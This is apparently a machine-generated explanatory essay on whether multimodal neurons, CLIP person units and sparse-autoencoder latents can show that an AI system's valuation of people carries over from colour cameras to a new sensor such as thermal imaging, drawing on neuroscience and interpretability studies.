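# Multimodal neurons and modality-invariant features for people: can they show that valuation carries over to a new sensor?

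## The question and the terms it needs

A multimodal neuron is an artificial neuron that responds to the same person or concept in several kinds of input, such as a photograph of someone, a sketch of them and their printed name. Each kind of input, such as photographs, written text, speech or thermal images, is a modality. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, look for these neurons and for wider patterns of activity that behave the same way. Their findings bear on a question in AI safety. If a system has learned to treat people well while perceiving them through one sensor, and it has an internal feature for people that also responds through a second sensor, does that response show that the system will treat people well when it perceives them through the second sensor?

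Suppose a warehouse robot, trained on camera images and written instructions, has learned to slow down near people and to abandon a task rather than hit someone. Its makers then add a thermal camera so that it can work in the dark. When they ask whether anyone is standing in the aisle, it answers correctly nearly every time. This shows that it can detect people in thermal images, but not that it still gives weight to their safety when it picks a route. The part of the network that answers the question and the part that makes the robot avoid collisions may rely on different internal signals. The second part learned from colour images, in which people have faces, skin and clothing. If it came to depend on those details, a thermal silhouette may not supply them, and the robot could report a person in the aisle but fail to slow down or stop.

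Robots much like this exist. In *Safe-Night VLA*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm a thermal camera beside its colour and depth cameras. The arm ran on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. Yu and colleagues froze the part that processes images and text, fed it thermal pictures in false colour, and trained only the parts that turn its output into actions, using 600 human demonstrations. The tasks included picking the hot one of two identical-looking water bottles. Because they did not expect better perception to make the arm safe, they added a separate filter that computes the distance between the arm and the obstacles in a geometric model and corrects any movement that comes too close. Such a filter treats a box and a person alike, and it does not protect anything missing from its model. None of the tasks involved people,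 so the experiment does not show how the arm would treat one.

Teaching the robot its values again on thermal images would avoid the question, but little thermal training data is available. *ThermoAct* (2026), on another thermal robot, lists the lack of large thermal training sets as a major limitation. Developers therefore have a reason to hope that valuation carries over. Valuation here means whatever in the system makes outcomes for people count in its choices.

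### Activations, directions and features

A network consists of layers of units. For a given input, each unit outputs one number, called its activation, and the activations of a layer form a list of numbers, called a vector. An embedding is a single vector into which a network condenses a whole image or sentence for later use.

A direction is a fixed pattern across many units, written as a vector of the same length as the activation vector. An input's score on the direction is the dot product of the two vectors, calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For example, activations of (2, 0.2) score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.36 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). A feature is a unit or direction whose activation tracks one recognisable concept. A person feature tracks one individual, while a human feature tracks human beings in general. The robot needs a human feature because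 it has to spare strangers. A feature is modality-invariant if it responds to its concept in every modality tested.

Directions matter because single units are often hard to interpret. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey the usual explanation. A layer's activation vector is roughly a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

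h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d

When a layer has more features than units, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles, so the score on one direction is partly due to other features, which is called interference. Suppose a layer has two units, with the human direction at (1, 0) and a "warm surface" direction at (0.6, 0.8). A hot engine with a warm-surface value of 2 produces activations of (1.2, 1.6), so it scores 1.2 on the human direction even though no human is present.

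A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The entries of the dictionary are its latents. In the version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, the whole operation fits on one line:

x̂ = W_dec · TopK( W_enc (x − b) ) + b

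The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from the input x, then uses the matrix W_enc to compute a score for every latent. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. W_dec then adds up the directions of the remaining latents, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts the matrices to minimize the squared difference between x and the reconstruction x̂.

In a small example with the same two-unit layer, the dictionary has three latents: "human" (1, 0), "vehicle" (0, 1) and "warm surface" (0.6, 0.8). Encoding and decoding use the same directions, there is no offset, and k = 1, so only the highest-scoring latent stays active. A photograph of a worker produces activations of (2, 0.2). The latents score 2, 0.2 and 1.36, so only "human" stays active, and the reconstruction is (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.04. A thermal image of the same worker produces activations of (1.2, 1.7).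 The scores are 1.2, 1.7 and 2.08, so "warm surface" stays active and "human" drops to zero. The same concept has activated different latents in different modalities, which is a modality split. Using the plain dot product instead does not fix the test either, because the worker's thermal image and the hot engine both score 1.2 on the human direction.

Real dictionaries are far larger and less tidy. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. About 7% of these were dead, meaning that they never activated over 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and without countermeasures up to 90% of latents died in some of their runs. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstructions, its predictions were only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The reconstructions had lost a good deal of information, so a failed search for a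 human latent is weak evidence that the network has no human feature. Successful searches also need careful interpretation, because Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Testers don't always have to train an SAE from scratch, since Google's Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes, supplies ready-made ones for the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

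### How images and text come to share a network

Much of the work on multimodal features starts from CLIP, a pair of encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. One encoder turns an image into an embedding and the other does the same for a text, and both embeddings have length one, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and computes all N × N similarities. N of these belong to true pairs and N² − N to false ones. Training pushes the first group up and the second down, which is why the method is called contrastive. For image i the loss is

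−log( exp(s·cᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cᵢⱼ) )

where cᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i to text j and s is a learned scale with a ceiling of 100. A matching loss runs from texts to images, and the total is the average of the two.

The loss depends only on how the true pair compares with the false ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768 and s at its ceiling, the right caption gets a probability above 99.99% even when the true pair has a cosine of only 0.3 and the false pairs have cosines of 0.1. Training can therefore be nearly complete while an image and its caption are still far apart in the shared space. This allows a modality gap, the tendency of embeddings from different modalities to occupy separate regions. The objective also doesn't measure harm or benefit to the people in the pictures.

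A vision-language model (VLM) takes both images and text, and there are two broad ways to build one. The first is to attach an image encoder to an existing language model. The standard example is LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). CLIP's encoder turns the picture into visual features Z, and a trainable matrix W, the projector, converts them into H = WZ, vectors of the same size as the language model's word embeddings. The language model processes these vectors alongside the words of the prompt. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes two stages of training. In the first, only the projector learns, from captioned images, while the encoder and the language model stay frozen. In the second, the projector and part of the language model learn from examples of instructions and responses. The encoder's features for people and the language model's concept of a person therefore formed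 separately, so anyone who claims to have found a shared feature has to state which side of the projector it is on.

The second way is native multimodal training. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into mid-fusion, where features from separate encoders enter a joint network, and early fusion, where every input becomes a token in one common space from the start. The paper classes Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 as mid-fusion and Chameleon as early fusion, so a "native" model may still have a separate image encoder.

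Timing seems to matter as well as layout. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford varied when they introduced images during training. When images came late, the visual components learned less and the model relied on what it had already learned from text, an effect they call "vision laziness". They did not test thermal input, but a thermal camera added after training would also arrive late in either design, and something similar could plausibly happen to it. In *Thermo-VL* (2026), Thushara, Ranasinghe and colleagues tried to prevent such neglect. They attached a separate thermal encoder to a frozen VLM, trained it on 19,500 paired colour and thermal images, and masked patches of the colour image during training so that the model would rely on it less.

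### What valuation can mean

In a reinforcement learner the obvious place to look is the critic, the component that estimates how well things will go from here. *RL Token* (2026), which concerns robots that act on images and instructions, gives the standard definition of what a critic estimates:

Q(s, a) = E[ r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + … ]

The critic estimates the expected sum of future rewards after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards shrunk by a factor γ per step. If hitting someone carries a penalty of 100 points, γ is 0.9 and the collision is three steps ahead, it lowers the action's value by 100 × 0.9³, or about 73 points. *Reward Function Design* points out that the system generally evaluates complex plans by this learned estimate, not by the true reward. A critic that gives no weight to people in thermal images will therefore approve bad plans even if the programmers'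 reward function is faultless.

The critic's input also matters. According to *WCM* (Fei, Yu and colleagues, 2026), critics for robots of this kind mostly work from a single camera frame or from the VLM's internal activations for a single frame. If the critic uses the VLM's activations, it at least has access to a feature for people in the VLM. A critic that starts from the raw frame has to build its own detector of people, so a modality-invariant feature in the VLM is no evidence about valuation.

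A reward model is a network that scores another system's outputs, usually after training on human judgements of which output is better. Its valuation is the score, and its readout, the part that turns activations into a score or decision, is often a single direction at the last layer. Valuation is harder to identify in a chat model, because the reward model is used only during training and no component of the chat model outputs a value. Its valuation has to be inferred from behaviour, such as a stable pattern of preferring some outcomes to others or of refusing requests that would hurt someone. A tester can measure this pattern, for instance by the probability of refusal, but has to choose the measure and justify it.

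### Caring about the sensor or about people

The thermal-camera case reflects an older worry that a system trained only on sensor readings and rewards may come to care about the readings and not about the things that cause them. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this worry in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. In item 19, he argued that nobody knows how to use losses, sensory inputs and rewards to make a system's goals point at particular things in the environment rather than at "relatively shallow functions of the sense data and reward". He gave the example of a webcam, where no known function of the picture guarantees that every world with the right picture is safe for the people outside the frame. He allowed that goals might come to point at the world by accident, as human goals partly do. Item 17 is more directly relevant here, because in it he argued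 that nobody has a general way to verify that a trained system has a particular inner property.

Alex Turner replied in *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*. He argued that reward shapes the computations inside an agent, much as a chisel shapes wood, and that the agent need not end up wanting the reward or the sensor readings. Designers therefore don't need a sensor function that is safe to maximise. He added that nobody knows how to make a network care about its sensor readings either, but conceded that we also lack reliable methods for instilling human-compatible values in superintelligent agents.

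Turner's second point seems right to me as far as it goes, but it

 leaves the outcome of any given training run open. As long as people reach the robot only through one colour camera, "avoid harming people" and "avoid this sort of picture" fit the training equally well, and behaviour on more colour images cannot tell them apart. Human beings show that the first outcome is possible. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, traces compassion to crude inborn detectors of faces, voices and touch. These train a richer model of what counts as a fellow human, which then also responds to mere thoughts of people far away. But in his account this depends on a special arrangement: the richer model updates only while the inborn detectors signal that a person is present, and so experience with absent people does not erode it. Ordinary training of a robot's critic includes nothing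 of the kind by default.

Stuart Armstrong calls the broader problem "model splintering" in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview. A model splinters when the features or concepts underlying a goal or reward function break down. A new sensor is a mild case and a convenient test, since people stay the same and only their appearance to the system changes. If valuation survives the change, the system values something more general than colour pictures of people. What it values could still be a function of sensor data, though a more abstract one, and Yudkowsky's objection would then apply to any world in which people come to harm while the human feature stays inactive.

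### The argument in four links

The proposed verification runs from a shared feature to shared valuation, and each of its four links can fail separately.

1. A human feature exists for the old sensor. Some direction scores high on photographs with people in them and low on otherwise similar photographs without.
2. The same feature responds through the new sensor. The tester keeps the direction fixed, and it also separates thermal images with people from those without. Fitting a fresh direction to the thermal images would show only that the information is there.
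3. Valuation reads that feature. If the tester changes the score on the direction for a photograph and leaves the rest of the activations alone, the critic's estimate, the reward score or the rate of refusal changes with it.
4. Valuation reads the feature in the same way when the input comes from the new sensor. The same change, made on a thermal image, moves valuation in the same direction and by a similar amount.

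Multimodal neurons that respond to both a person's face and their printed name bear on the first two links, but the other two need a different kind of evidence. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale that runs from presence in the network to an explanation of what the network computes. A successful probe, a simple classifier that reads a named property from the activations, belongs near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature and measuring the change in behaviour, because a feature can fit its description perfectly and still play no part in what the network does.

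The fourth link is easy to overlook, and a small invented case shows how it can break while the others hold. Let the robot's cost for a collision be

cost = 20 × max(0, human + texture − 1.5)

where "human" is the score on the human feature and "texture" is the score on a feature for skin and cloth in visible light. A photograph of a worker scores 1 on both, so the cost is 10. Erase the human score and the cost falls to 0, which confirms that valuation reads the feature. A thermal image of the worker also scores 1 on the human feature, but 0 on texture. The sum stays below the threshold and the cost is 0. A tester who stopped after the third link would have found a human feature, seen it respond equally through both cameras, proved that the collision cost depends on it, and approved a robot that puts no price on hitting people in the dark.

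The second link in the chain can also fail without any danger to people. Valuation might read one feature for people in photographs and another for people in thermal images, and give both full weight. A tester who finds separate features for the two modalities therefore still has to check what valuation reads in the thermal images before declaring the robot unsafe.

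## Units and features that respond to a person in several forms

The first two links of this argument require a feature that responds to people in more than one kind of input. The best-documented candidates respond to particular individuals, most of them famous. Neuroscientists described the earliest examples, cells in the human brain, in 2005. Interpretability researchers later found units in CLIP that behave similarly, and then latents in a large language model that respond to both text and pictures.

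### Concept cells in the human brain

Recording from single cells in a living person's brain requires surgery, so researchers work with patients who need the surgery anyway. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Before surgeons remove the tissue where the seizures begin, they may implant electrodes for several days to locate it, and the patients can take part in experiments during that time. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Fine wires at the tip of each electrode pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses of brain cells, from several cells at once. Software then groups the spikes by shape to work out which cell each one came from. Neurophysiologists call a cell isolated this way a single unit, and they call a group of cells they cannot separate a multi-unit.

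The electrodes often sit in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is central to memory. Cells there respond to very few things, so the researchers first have to find out which. In a screening session of about half an hour, the patient looks at around 100 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals, relatives and friends. Each picture appears six times, for one second each time. The researchers note which cells responded to which pictures and return within a few hours with more pictures of the same person or object.

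Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded 993 units, 343 of them single units, in eight patients while they looked at pictures. They counted a response when a unit's spikes exceeded its resting average by five standard deviations, and 132 units responded to at least one picture. To test whether a unit tracked a particular person, they calculated the area under an ROC curve, which is the chance that a random picture of the person produces more spikes than a random picture of anything else, with ties counting as half. A unit whose spikes do not distinguish the two groups scores 0.5. One unit in the hippocampus scored 1.00 for the actress Jennifer Aniston, which means that each of seven photographs of her produced more spikes than any of the 80 other pictures. The researchers repeated the calculation for 99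 random sets of seven pictures and accepted a unit only if the real set scored higher than every random one. Of the 132 units, 51 passed, and 38 of these tracked a person.

The Aniston unit did not respond when Aniston appeared beside the actor Brad Pitt. Testing a network only on solo portraits could miss this kind of failure, and people in a warehouse are often near others.

A unit in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume as Catwoman, to a drawing of her, and to her name printed on a screen. It did not respond to pictures of someone else as Catwoman. Printed letters share no shape or colour with a face, so the unit cannot have been responding to a visual detail common to the pictures and the name.

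A third example shows that such responses depend on what the viewer takes the picture to be. A multi-unit responded to photographs of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera" and to photographs of the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the opera house. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore counted the two buildings as one landmark. That was reasonable for a study of memory, but a safety test must count such mistakes as errors, because consistent features do not protect a crouching worker whom a robot takes for a sack.

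Quian Quiroga and his collaborators added sound in *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), in which patients looked at three pictures of a person, read the person's name and heard a computer-synthesised voice say it. Roy's *An extension of the localist representation theory* (2013) quotes the results for two cells, one that responded to the television host Oprah Winfrey and one that responded to Saddam Hussein, the former ruler of Iraq. Medical Xpress' *Oprah, Luke Skywalker and Maradona* (2009) describes another cell, which responded to the footballer Diego Maradona.

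| Person | Pictures | Written name | Spoken name | Further detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halle Berry | Yes, including a drawing | Yes | Not tested | No response to pictures of Catwoman that were not her |
| Oprah Winfrey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker response to the actress Whoopi Goldberg |
| Saddam Hussein | Yes | Yes | Yes | No response to other pictures, texts or sounds |
| Diego Maradona | Yes | Yes | Yes | Responded to a picture in which his face was not visible |

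The same team found cells that responded to Quian Quiroga's own picture and name, although the patient had first met him only a day or two earlier. The brain can evidently extend this kind of response to a new person quickly. Extending it to a new sense is a different task, since the patient had been seeing faces and reading names for decades. A robot with a new thermal camera has the opposite problem, because it already has the concept of a person but lacks experience with the sensor.

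### How many cells respond to both, and how similarly

Most cells that respond to a picture do not respond to the name. In 2005, only 8 of the 132 responsive units (6%) responded to a person and to that person's name but to no other name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent count, which is higher. Of 1,415 units recorded in 17 patients, 314 responded to exactly one picture, and 86 of those (27%) also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. Niediek and colleagues call only these 86 units concept cells. The share was highest in the amygdala (40 of 93), followed by the hippocampus (31 of 98) and the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex (15 of 123).

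Much of the gap between 6% and 27% may come from how the two teams counted. The 2005 figure is a share of all units that responded to any picture, and the team presented names in only 18 of its 21 sessions. As a share of the 38 units that reliably tracked a person, the same eight units make up about a fifth. The 2026 count includes objects as well as people, and it mixes single units with multi-units. A multi-unit that responds to both a face and a name could consist of two cells, one for each. A tester who reads that some percentage of features are multimodal should first check what the percentage is a share of.

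Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, made the most careful comparison of responses to different forms of a person. They presented three pictures of each person, the written name and the synthesised spoken name, 30 times each instead of the usual six. In six patients they found 35 responsive units, of which 31 were single units, so multi-units can explain little of the result. Some units responded to more than one person, which gave 47 pairings of a unit with a person. The unit responded consistently to the different pictures in 77% of the pairings, to the written name in 38% and to the spoken name in 45%. It met the criteria for the pictures and both forms of the name in only 28%.

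From these results and earlier ones, Rey and colleagues estimated that if a photograph of Bill Clinton activates 100 cells in the medial temporal lobe, about 80 of them would also respond to a second photograph of him and about 40 to his written name. About 4 would respond to a photograph of his wife, Hillary Clinton, and fewer than one to a photograph of someone unrelated, such as the footballer Lionel Messi.

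Even cells that respond to both a person's picture and their name often respond differently to each. When a cell responded to two pictures of the same person, Rey and colleagues found a significant difference in strength in 20% of cases and a difference in timing in 8%. The figures were 35% and 44% between a picture and the written name, and 37% and 55% between a picture and the spoken name. The researchers argue that these differences help memory, because they let a person remember whether they saw an event, heard about it or read about it.

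The smaller overlap could cause trouble for a readout that uses a threshold, as the missing texture score did for the robot's collision cost. If a process reacted only when at least half of the original 100 cells were active, the second photograph would trigger it but the written name would not, even though the cells still distinguish Clinton's name from other people's names very well.

These recordings don't show that the brain has one cell per person. Roy defends a version of the "grandmother cell" idea, named after a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother. He cites the Oprah and Saddam cells as evidence that a single cell can encode a complex concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues had already argued against this reading, partly because some units responded to two people and partly because they found pictures that worked so quickly. If a patient knew 10,000 people and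 things and each cell responded to just one, only about 1% of cells would respond to any picture in a set of 100, but 13% of the recorded units did respond to at least one picture. The researchers chose pictures that mattered to the patients, which explains some of the excess, but probably not all of it. In their 2014 review, Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that each cell helps encode 50 to 150 people or objects, and that up to a million of the region's billion cells help encode any one of them. They treat both numbers as upper limits. If these numbers are roughly right, activity in one cell cannot identify a person, and the Aniston cell probably also responds to things that the researchers didn't test.

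These cells respond late in the chain of processing, which also limits what they can show. They start to respond about 300 milliseconds after a picture appears, at least 100 milliseconds later than areas that analyse shapes and faces. They respond only if the patient recognises the picture, even when the image and viewing time are the same. They can also respond with nothing on the screen. When patients studied by Niediek and colleagues retold a story from memory, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more during the five seconds before the matching picture came up. People who have lost parts of this region on both sides of the brain can generally still perceive images normally.

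Concept cells therefore seem to receive the result of recognition and use it for memory. Any brain processes that react to people before recognition is complete cannot depend on these cells. Similarly, a feature in a late layer of a network is little evidence about a collision penalty that takes its input from an earlier layer. None of these experiments measured what the patients wanted for the people on the screen, and the cells for Oprah Winfrey and Saddam Hussein behaved in much the same way.

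### Person units in CLIP

Neural networks are far easier to search than brains, because a researcher can record every unit and show the network as many pictures as they like. Goh, Olah and colleagues studied the image encoders of several of OpenAI's CLIP models this way in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They focused on the last convolutional layer of a mid-sized model, where each unit's activation depends on the whole picture.

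The researchers used three methods to work out what a unit responds to. They collected the images from a large dataset that activated it most strongly. They also used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts an artificial image to raise the unit's activation. Finally, they turned English words into images of text and ranked the words by how strongly each activated the unit. In a sample of 50 units, they could interpret 76%. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense separately, and 6% remained unexplained.

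Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh noticed the first multimodal unit while looking at dataset images. It responded to photographs of people dressed as Spider-Man, to comics and drawings of him, and to images of the word "spider". It also responded to photographs of spiders and to spider-themed icons, so part of its response to text may come from the animal rather than the character. The team found other units that combined concepts with similar-looking names, including one for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. When a unit responds to a person's printed name, a tester should therefore also try similar names and words that share letters with it.

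In this work, "text" means writing inside an image, such as a sign or a caption. Goh and colleagues did not study CLIP's separate text encoder, because the contrastive loss trains it to agree with the image encoder. A photograph, a sketch and a printed name all reach the network as pixels through the same input. The finding is remarkable because pixels that spell a name look nothing like a face, but it shows invariance to the form of a picture within one sensor and does not involve a second sensor with its own encoder. Because CLIP can read, written labels can mislead it about what an object is. The team also found no case in which a model connected words in a non-Latin script with their meaning, so a person unit might respond to a name in English but not to the same name in Arabic.

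The team studied the unit for Donald Trump most closely because he was the only person with a unit in every CLIP model they examined. Looking only at the images that activate a unit most can be misleading, so the team gathered about 650 images that activated the Trump unit to different degrees and sorted them by hand into categories. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, over 90% were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. Political associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the unit less strongly. When the team labelled images for another unit, which responds to mental illness, they hid the activations from the person doing the labelling, and other testers would do well to do the same.

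Images of some people lowered the Trump unit's activation. Four of the labelled images concerned black or gay rights, and all four produced strongly negative values. Because four images are weak evidence, the team searched the web for "black rights" and "gay rights" and measured the unit's response to the top ten results for each. These images reliably produced activations around three to six standard deviations below zero, and photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. consistently produced activations at least four below. This is harmless in a feature meant to track one politician, but similar associations would be a problem in a feature meant to detect people in general, because some groups would score lower than others. An average over all the test images could hide this difference, so testers should report scores for each group separately.

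Goh and colleagues describe a person unit as a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak. The brain cells show something similar. The Oprah cell, for example, also responds to Whoopi Goldberg, but more weakly. But only about 4% of the cells that respond to one person also respond to a close associate, whereas the Trump unit's response falls gradually as the association with Trump weakens. With a graded unit, the tester has to choose a threshold, which determines whether the unit counts as a detector of Trump or of his political circle.

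CLIP has no dedicated unit for most of the people it can recognise. It represents them with combinations of units, many of them related in meaning. For example, these models have no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but a unit for the television series *Friends* responds to her, and the Trump unit helps to represent Mike Pence. People with their own unit tend to appear often in the training data and to provoke strong reactions, but chance also plays a part, since the set of people differs from model to model. A search that examines one unit at a time will therefore miss most of the people the network recognises, which is one reason researchers moved from units to directions.

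### Person latents in a language model

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model that accepts text and images. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. A training penalty, rather than the TopK rule, limited the number of active latents, and fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. Most latents did not correspond to any single unit. For 82% of a random sample from the smallest SAE, no unit in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

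The researchers trained all three SAEs on activations from text alone, but some of the latents also responded to images. The clearest case is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to English mentions of the bridge, to the opening of its Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and to photographs of it. A latent for security flaws in computer code responded to pictures of people getting past security measures. One for hidden back doors in software responded to pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive.

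This result is encouraging for the plan to fix a direction in one modality and test it in another, because the SAE's directions worked on images even though the SAE had never processed one. But Claude 3 Sonnet had already learned to handle images during its own training. The result therefore shows that a tool built on text can find features that the model already shares between text and images. It is weaker evidence that the plan would work for a camera added after training.

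There is less evidence about people. Templeton and colleagues found latents for many famous individuals, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and the chemist Rosalind Franklin. Each responds to descriptions of the person and to the relevant history, but all the examples given are passages of text. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to images as well as text, so the Einstein latent may well respond to his photograph, but the examples do not show this.

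For one person, they did show that the model uses the latent. They gave it the unfinished sentence "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and switched off latents one at a time to see which affected the answer, Sacramento. The latent for Bryant was among the five with the largest effect, along with latents for California, capitals, Los Angeles and his team, the Los Angeles Lakers. They admit that they picked a favourable example. The experiment tested whether the model uses a person feature to recall facts, in text only, and did not test valuation. It also showed that a latent's strong response is a poor guide to how the network uses it, since only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effect, and the Lakers latent ranked 70th by activation.

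When Templeton and colleagues used images to search for latents, they found a group that responded strongly to many pictures regardless of content. To remove these, they discarded any latent that was also active on a photograph of the singer Taylor Swift. The Golden Gate Bridge latent ranked first for a picture of the bridge only after this step. Without such a control image, a tester could easily mistake a latent that means little more than "this is a picture" for a feature of the thing pictured. The control for a human feature should be a picture of the same scene with nobody in it, because a photograph of a different person would remove the latent the tester is looking for.

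Most of the evidence for these latents concerns specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the latent is active. To measure it, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 passages per latent matched the latent's description. At high activations, nearly all the passages matched. The researchers found it much harder to measure sensitivity, the chance that the latent is active when the concept is present. Over 90% of the images that most strongly activate CLIP's Trump unit relate to Trump, which is also a measure of specificity.

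Safety depends mainly on sensitivity. Suppose a robot's human latent is active in 60 of 100 thermal images that show a worker and in none of 100 images of an empty aisle. Its specificity is perfect, since a worker is present whenever it is active, but the robot would still miss the worker in the other 40 images. Researchers usually find features by looking at what activates them most, which cannot reveal these misses. A tester has to start from images that contain people and count how often the latent stays inactive.

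Most people also have no latent in an SAE. Templeton and colleagues found that an SAE is likely to have a latent for a concept only if the concept appears in the training text at least roughly once per n words, where n is the number of latents that are not dead. Their largest SAE had about 12 million live latents, so it probably has none for a person whose name appears less than about once in 12 million words. An SAE would need about a billion live latents to cover someone mentioned once in a billion words. The model may still be able to recall facts about a person who has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest SAE.

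### Spoken names and voices

A synthesised voice spoke the names in these brain recordings, so the experiments do not show whether the same cells respond to the person's own voice saying something other than the name.

A robot with a microphone needs to distinguish hearing a person's name from hearing a person. Someone who is named may be in another country, but a voice is evidence that someone is nearby, whatever the words are. The robot should slow down when it hears a cough behind a shelf, but has no reason to when two managers on the radio discuss a colleague. A feature that responds to photographs of people and to the spoken word "person" could miss the cough and respond to the radio conversation. Testing hearing as a second sensor therefore requires recordings of people who are present, including sounds without words.

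Timing complicates such tests. A picture appears all at once, but a spoken name takes time to say, and the brain cells responded later to names than to pictures. For sounds that produced no clear response, Rey and colleagues shifted the time window in which they counted spikes a further 100 milliseconds later. The same problem arises in a network that takes in audio as a sequence of tokens. If the tester reads the activations at a token where the speaker has only got as far as "Op", the feature may look absent even though it would activate at a later token.

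There is much less evidence on sound in networks. Neither Goh and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues tested any audio, so the CLIP units and the Claude latents cannot support a claim about speech. If researchers train SAEs on a model that processes both text and speech, some latents will be active on both, but this alone does not show that they represent one concept. Templeton and colleagues found latents in text that respond to a position in a list whatever the item is. In a model that turns text into speech, a latent could similarly respond to a full stop in the text and to the matching pause in the audio. To show that a latent represents a person, a tester would have to change the name while keeping the rest of the sentence and the speaker's voice the same, and check that the latent's activation changes with the name in both text and audio. Changing the speaker but not the words would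 test whether the latent responds to the voice.

### From famous people to people in general

A robot that works among strangers needs a feature that responds to any human, and the brain cells are not a promising model for one. Rey and colleagues' 2014 review reports that cells were most likely to respond to the patients themselves, their relatives and the researchers who visited them every day, followed by celebrities and then unfamiliar faces. This makes sense for cells that serve memory. But if a robot's collision penalty depended on a feature that also responded more to familiar people, the penalty would protect regular staff better than visitors.

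Cells that respond to whole categories are closer to what the robot needs. Roy lists human cells that respond to faces, animals or houses as a class, and others that respond to gender or facial expression. In the monkey amygdala, some cells respond selectively to monkey faces, human faces or objects. He acknowledges that nearly all of this evidence comes from vision. Researchers have mostly used only pictures to test the cells known to respond to people as a class, and the cells known to respond across the senses mostly respond to particular people and things.

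The networks show a similar gap. Goh and colleagues compare the Spider-Man unit with a general person detector from Inception v1, an older image classifier. The detector responds to photographs of faces, but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. Unlike CLIP, Inception v1 did not learn from captions, so its detector is weak evidence about what newer models do. The families of units they describe in CLIP include ones for particular people, emotions, and traits such as age and gender, but none for human beings in general.

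Rarity is unlikely to be the obstacle in a large language model, since words for people are common throughout its training text. The concept may instead be spread over many latents. Templeton and colleagues found that a single latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest, each covering a narrower aspect of the city. A human latent could similarly split into latents for workers, children, crowds and faces seen up close. If only some of these responded to thermal images, the results would depend on which one the tester picked. It is safer to collect all the latents that respond to people in photographs and test each one, as well as their sum, on the new sensor.

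## Choosing test inputs that separate a person from a mention of one

Before collecting latents that respond to people, a tester has to decide whether those latents should track a named individual or any human being. The tester also has to choose between topic features, which respond when the input is about people, and presence features, which respond when somebody is physically within range of the sensor.

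As far as the experiments show, concept cells and the person units in CLIP track topics, whether or not the person is present. The patient whose cell responded to seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston saw her only on a screen. A unit that responds to a person's photograph, sketch and printed name can respond to all three when the person is absent, so the variety of inputs that makes it impressive is also a reason to suspect that it tracks a topic. When OpenAI announced the CLIP units, it wrote that they generalise "across the literal and the iconic". Some of the benchmarks on which CLIP beat earlier systems include sketches, cartoons and statues, and a model scores points by naming the object they portray. A test for presence has to count the same answers as errors.

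The robot has to protect strangers, so tests with named individuals can mislead in two ways. A strong response to a celebrity is little evidence of how the model responds to strangers, and a weak one may only mean that the model is bad at recognizing faces. Li and Shi (2026), in *Parametric Multimodal User Memory*, matched photographs of 20 people taken at different ages. Matching with a VLM's visual tokens found the right person 54% of the time, compared with 81% for a dedicated face-recognition network. But the VLM was good at locating the person a user meant in a picture of two people, which is closer to what the robot needs.

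### When a written word replaces the object

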